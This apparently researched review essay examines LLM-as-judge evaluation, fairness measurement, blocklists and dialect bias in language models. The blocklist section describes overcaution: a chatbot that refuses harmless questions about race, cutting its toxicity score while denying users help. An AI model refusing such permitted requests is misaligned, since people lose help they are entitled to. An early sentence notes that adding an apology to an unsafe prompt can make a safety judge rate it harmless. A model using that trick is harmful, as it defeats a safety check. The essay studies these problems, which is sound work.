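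The argument also applies to evidence against LLM judges, since a low correlation with poor human ratings doesn't prove that the judge is wrong. Objections that don't depend on human ratings are stronger. Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which judges favored longer answers, changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, or gave higher scores to text from related models. In one study, adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless.

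Tests in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) support the distinction between a consistent judge and a valid one. Researchers made small edits to texts, some changing only the style and others changing the meaning in ways that human annotators had confirmed. Seven judges scored 0.945 for stability under the style edits but only 0.319 for responsiveness to the changes in meaning. They tended to notice when a claim covered more cases but not when it became more certain. For example, such a judge might catch a change from "some patients" to "all patients" but miss one from "may help" to "helps".

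Agreement among LLM judges can also hide a dispute among human experts. Akarajaradwong and Nutanong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 LLMs grade the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. All 29 graders agreed closely on the ten answers for which the official rubric determined the grade. The examiners split on the other five, and none of the models reproduced the minority reading. Adding more models to this panel would have made the majority reading look more certain without representing the minority one.

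LLM judges do better when someone has specified what a good answer contains. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge checked the work of AI agents against written grading notes. Its agreement with a human rater, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on the same items. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people for task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high for two more subjective rubrics.

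It is fairer to hold an LLM judge to the rate at which people agree with one another than to expect it to agree with them every time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time about which of two research reports was better, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. This suggests that some disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task, though ten pairs of reports are too few to establish that the judge was better than an expert.

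A more capable judge can't correct for a badly chosen question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an LLM judge that was supposed to count false statements made by a team of AI agents. The judge looked for anything incompatible with the facts, so when an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge blamed that agent for it. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring rule. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of newer methods, covers judges that run checks and gather evidence before they decide. These methods should help when a judge lacks information, but they wouldn't have fixed the scoring rule.

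### Correcting a judge's errors

The best reply to the critique is that a judge doesn't have to be unbiased if evaluators know how it errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start with a judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect. People label a smaller calibration set, which shows how often the judge accepts correct answers (q₁) and rejects incorrect ones (q₀). If p is the share of answers that the judge accepts in the main test, then:

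estimated share correct = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A system that is right half the time scores 60%, because the judge accepts 45 of every 50 correct answers and 15 of every 50 incorrect ones. The formula converts that 60% back to 50%. A system that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a 40-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 24 points in the uncorrected scores.

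The correction saves human work only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose the system is right half the time, the LLM judge is calibrated on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and it can then judge unlimited answers. The 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, by the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. Having people label 200 random answers, without using the judge, would give a margin of about 7 points. If the judge were right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the margin would fall to about 3 points, and the judge would be worth using.

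The method also requires the judge's error rates to be the same in calibration and in the main test. This requirement is not met when the judge favors one system's style and the evaluator applies a single correction to every system. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates a remedy with an invented student who tests a plain-writing mode. The LLM judge scores longer answers higher, which puts the shorter, plainer answers at a disadvantage. To correct for this, the student labels 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version produced them.

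Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and assume that raters agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Their method therefore addresses bias in LLM judges, but not the possibility that the human ratings may be invalid. A pharmacy could use it to estimate how often pharmacists would approve its chatbot's answers, but the pharmacy would still have to show that the approved answers help patients.

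### How product teams combine people and models

Product teams were using LLM judges alongside people by 2024. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and received 332 survey responses, 182 of them to the section on LLMs. The response rate was under 3%, so the percentages are a rough guide even to Microsoft. Manual effort was a challenge for 76.6%. (Van der Maden and colleagues misreport this as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.)

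Of the respondents, 50.6% had tried LLM judges, and nearly all of those had found them at least somewhat useful. But 65.6% reported that evaluations with LLMs were unreliable and often had to be repeated to find out whether a failure was real. Some teams had an LLM do a first pass and then had people check its verdicts. Nahar and colleagues also found teams using LLM judges unnecessarily, such as to check code syntax, which an ordinary program can do more reliably.

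A newer survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), asked practitioners how they evaluate their deployed or pilot AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 31 who answered this question, 74% used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 39% used both. According to the abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one they relied on most.

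Human checking in this survey also includes experts approving each action before an agent carries it out, as happens in some products. This practice was less prominent in 2022. It protects the user at the time, but it measures quality only if somebody records and analyzes the decisions.

Pan and colleagues also conducted 20 case studies, in which every team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. In two of them, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence answers along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample gives the team a chance to catch errors the judge makes with high confidence.

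## Fairness, harm and the idea of neutral language

A text generator can do well on average and still treat some people worse than others. It causes an allocational harm when it unfairly denies people an opportunity or a resource, as a résumé summarizer would if it left out the qualifications of applicants who write in a particular dialect. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) covers the other main kind, representational harm, which occurs when a system portrays some social groups less favorably than others, demeans them or fails to recognize that they exist. A companion paper, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), gives the example of a system naming only men when a user asks for talented soccer players.

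Zhou and colleagues put both kinds of harm under the heading "fairness and inclusion". Many of their interviewees worried about these harms, but few survey respondents measured them systematically.

| Answer | All | Academia only | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematically measures toxic language | 30% | 23% | 37% |
| Systematically measures other fairness and inclusion issues | 20% | 10% | 30% |
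| Considers fairness a separate research area from NLG evaluation | 36% | 26% | 47% |
| Considers fairness less important for academic prototypes | 34% | 26% | 43% |
| Thinks fairness can be measured effectively only in deployment | 33% | 26% | 40% |

With about 30 people in each group, most of these gaps could be due to chance. The other 80% in the second row didn't necessarily ignore fairness, since respondents could also say they assessed it informally or through another metric. Some of the 36% may have been describing how the field divides its work. One interviewee said reviewers count benchmarks and don't ask whether a model has become more or less biased.

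Zhou and colleagues also report that about 37% of respondents thought their project had no adverse impacts. That figure comes from a write-in question about which ethical issues or adverse impacts people were "concerned about". Someone who wrote "none" may have thought harm was possible but unlikely. The question also came before the survey defined fairness and inclusion, so respondents may have been thinking only of toxic language, as many interviewees did.

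Published papers from the same period show a similar lack of attention. *Responsible AI Considerations in Text Summarization Research* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 333 papers from 2020 to 2022. Blodgett, Olteanu and Trischler worked on both this review and the 2022 study. Only 45 of the papers (about 14%) had a section on ethics, and most of those sections dealt with data, including copyright and privacy. About 63% of the papers didn't discuss their own limitations, though some conferences did not yet require this. Researchers rarely, if ever, used bias as a quality criterion.

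### Whether prototypes need a fairness check

One interviewee hadn't thought much about ethics because the models were "mostly just a proof of concept" and would probably never be deployed. This is reasonable up to a point, because a model that nobody uses can't put anyone out of work, and its evaluators have to guess whom it might affect.

Zhou and colleagues reply that people sometimes repurpose prototypes, or build products on academic work that was never meant for deployment. They don't estimate how often this happens, but the summarization papers suggest that many researchers don't rule out such uses. About 55% of the 224 papers that introduced a system presented it as general-purpose or named no particular use. About half of those general-purpose systems had been developed or tested only on news. Reuse has also become common, since most of the product builders van der Maden and colleagues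 interviewed in 2025 were working with models someone else had trained.

The reply is therefore strong for released models but weak for a class project that a student deletes. Its strength also depends on the harm. A researcher can test whether a summarizer gives people the wrong pronouns before anyone uses it. It is much harder to learn without deployment whether its summaries cause applicants to lose interviews, so the third of respondents who consider deployment necessary are partly right.

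Some interviewees left fairness to whoever would refine the output later, while another left it to researchers because product teams lacked the time. If both groups do this, waiting for deployment could mean that nobody works on fairness.

### What blocklists remove

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words or phrases that developers can use to reject a system's outputs or remove documents from its training data. Most of the interviewees used blocklists. One found them appealing because they are easy to understand, explain and adjust, but doubted that they covered enough. Blocklists can miss a sentence that demeans a group without using any listed word.

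Blocklists can also remove too much. A list that contains a slur blocks insults, but it also blocks a victim's account of being called that name and a group's own friendly use of the word. Harvey and colleagues warn that such errors can erase the groups the list was supposed to protect. Banning whole topics has a similar effect. One of the 2022 interviewees pointed out that a system that refuses to discuss sensitive subjects is probably refusing to discuss things that marginalized people care about more.

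This loss can look like progress on a toxicity score. Suppose a chatbot stops answering any question that mentions race. Its rate of toxic answers falls, but a user who wants advice about racism at work gets no help. To notice the problem, the team would also have to count how often the chatbot refuses harmless questions, and about which topics. Only 25% of survey respondents systematically measured which topics their system tends to generate.

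Zhou and colleagues say that 21% of respondents always or often use blocklists, but the survey question covered any intentional attempt to block certain content. Its examples included classifiers (programs that label text, for instance as toxic) and cleaning the training data, so the share who regularly use blocklists could be well below 21%. The gap between academics (7%) and non-academics (37%) is probably too large to be due to chance, but it too concerns blocking of any kind.

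### The case against neutral language

In the survey, 52% agreed that generated text should follow the standard grammar of its language, and 57% said a system should have a neutral voice. When asked about their own system, 30% said they aimed for a neutral voice, 8% aimed for "no voice", and 33% did not aim for it to capture any voice.

Zhou and colleagues connect these answers to language ideologies, which are shared beliefs about language and the people who use it. One such belief is that some ways of speaking are correct and suitable for public use while others are not. Spelled out, their argument has four steps:

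1. Every text uses some variety of a language, so no text is voiceless.
2. People tend to regard the socially favored variety as neutral or correct.
3. Evaluators who reward "neutral" or "grammatical" text therefore reward that variety and penalize others.
4. Systems that developers build to pass such evaluations will avoid or correct the other varieties, which excludes their speakers.

In African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, "She be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working now. The sentence flows well and many native speakers of English would write it, so it meets the survey's definitions of fluency and naturalness. A checker for standard English would still mark it as an error, and if the checker changed it to the standard "She is working", the meaning would be wrong.

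Word overlap can produce the same result. Suppose the human-written reference is "She is usually working". All three words of "She is working" appear in it, but only two of the three words in "She be working" do, even though only "She be working" means the same as the reference.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, because a system that writes about habits will often have to choose between the two varieties, even though many sentences belong to both. The second step comes from research on language and society, and the survey adds little to it. The survey's grammar question gave the example that an English model should follow the rules of standard English. People who agreed want standard English but may not consider it neutral.

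"Neutral" can also mean impersonal. The survey defined voice as a particular style or persona, and several industry interviewees understood it that way when they said they wanted to match a company's voice. Someone who wants news summaries without opinions or jokes could ask for a neutral voice without having any view on dialects. "She be working" is neutral in this sense. So the 57% can't be read as the share of people who hold the ideology. The 33% is even less informative, because "We do not aim for it to capture any voice" may mean only that the team has no goal for voice.

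Standard English can also suit the task. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about when they would want a language model to use African American Language. Daumé, another author of the 2022 study, took part in this research. Respondents tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings, such as email, and were more open to African American Language in casual ones, such as text messages. Many wanted to switch between the two themselves. These preferences are a good reason for a business-email assistant to default to standard English, but they don't justify marking "She be working" as bad English or correcting it in a message to a friend.

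The largest gap in the argument is that the survey measured practitioners' beliefs, not harm. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about what evaluations and systems do, so they need evidence beyond the survey.

### How models treat dialects

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 tweets in African American Language, which a model translated into standard English. The researchers gave six language models the start of a tweet and compared how well each predicted the two versions of the rest. All six predicted the standard version better, even when the tweet had begun in African American Language. On one test set, Llama-3.1-70B had a perplexity of 67.7 for the African American continuations and 15.5 for the standard ones. A team that used perplexity to score fluency would penalize the dialect heavily.

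Part of that gap may instead exist because a language model wrote the standard versions, and machine-written text tends to be easy for other models to predict. When the researchers asked the models to choose the better continuation, the results were less uniform. After an African American opening, Phi-4 chose the standard version 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose the African American one 63.4% of the time. On a separate test set, Gemma-3 chose the African American one only 42.9% of the time, so Gemma-3 may not be a real exception. The preference for standard English was weaker with forms like "be working" than with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

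Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning on traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulateness. The standard versions generally received better ratings. The gaps usually grew when the models rated both versions together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, though some additional Llama models did not consistently show the increase. LLM judges often compare texts in pairs, so the format could make a bias worse. However, these ratings concerned stereotyped traits, and a judge given a precise question about factual accuracy might show less bias.

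Reward models are a more direct test of step 4, because developers use their scores to train language models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts that each had a better and a worse answer. When the text was translated into African American Language, the models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often. One model correctly scored a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN above an answer that revealed it, but reversed that ranking after the translation. The models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training on these scores would encourage a system to answer in mainstream English.

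These translations were generated with fixed rules, and reviewers had found such text only moderately natural, so the models may have been reacting partly to awkward writing. On human-written pairs, six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African American versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Many of the gaps were small. Mire and colleagues note that these pairs, mostly social media posts without prompts, were unlike the text reward models usually score. Even so, the mixed result is a reason not to treat the larger gaps in the translated text as settled.

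Comparing a language model's ratings with people's won't necessarily reveal a bias, because people may share it. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), both people and language models rated emails by learners of Japanese below native speakers' rewritings of the same content. If the models had been evaluated by how well their ratings correlated with the human ones, this shared penalty would have counted as accuracy.

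LLM judges can be inconsistent across languages without favoring English. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four LLM judges the same pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of their preferences changed when the text was not in English. But when the two answers were translations of each other, the judges mostly called a tie, and when they did pick one, it was more often the Chinese answer.

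Dialect can also affect the help people receive. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reworded test questions in several English dialects. Among questions the models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy on one test fell by 7 to 20 points in Singaporean English and African American English. Counting only these questions exaggerates the drop, since their scores could only fall, but average accuracy across all questions was also lower.

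Together, these experiments give good support to step 3 as it applies to automated scoring, and some support to step 4. They don't show that evaluators' beliefs caused the bias, because models could learn it from their training text whatever their developers think about grammar. But those beliefs may still affect whether anyone looks for the bias. In 2022, only 18% of respondents systematically measured their system's linguistic style, though another 43% assessed it informally. None of the 45 ethics sections that Liu and colleagues read appeared to treat fluency or other linguistic qualities as an ethical matter.

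### Why ready-made fairness metrics go unused

Several of the 2022 interviewees wanted fairness metrics they could apply easily and at scale. One wished for a counterpart to ImageNet, the image collection that became a standard test for computer vision. In the survey, 34% agreed that automatic metrics could reliably evaluate fairness and inclusion.

Between June and August 2024, Harvey and colleagues, including Blodgett and Olteanu, interviewed 12 people whose work involved measuring representational harms. The interviewees knew of many public datasets, benchmarks and classifiers for this work, but no more than two interviewees used any given one, and all had met obstacles that kept them from using some of these tools.

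Validity was a frequent problem. One person examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many samples merely contained gendered words. Others found mislabeled examples, or tests that skipped the systematization step by never defining the harm. Half were uneasy about public benchmarks because the answers might have been in a model's training data.

Even a valid test may not fit the product. A team with a workplace assistant needed scenarios that arise at work, which general chat data didn't include. Stereotypes also vary by culture, so a list compiled for one country may miss those that matter in another. In the companion paper, 11 of the 12 interviewees raised validity and 11 raised fit.

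Teams also faced organizational obstacles. Some couldn't send customer data to an outside tool, or couldn't use a dataset because of its license. Others had no time to search for existing tests. One company wanted about 30 cases that must never fail, but had no obvious way to choose them from a large benchmark.

These findings make the wish reported in 2022 seem hard to meet, because fitting a test more closely to one product makes it less ready to use for the next. Harvey and colleagues recommend tests built from replaceable parts, with guidance for rechecking validity after each change. They haven't studied whether teams would use such tests.

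The interviews can't show how common the obstacles are. Cold emails to 73 practitioners led to one interview, so the researchers found the other participants through professional contacts, social media and referrals. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. Harvey and colleagues think those who agreed were probably more likely than most to have had trouble with public tests.

Some interviewees also said that colleagues saw little reason to measure representational harms, because current models rarely produce openly demeaning text. But a toxicity check would miss the harm when a system changes "She be working" to "She is working," because the output contains nothing demeaning.
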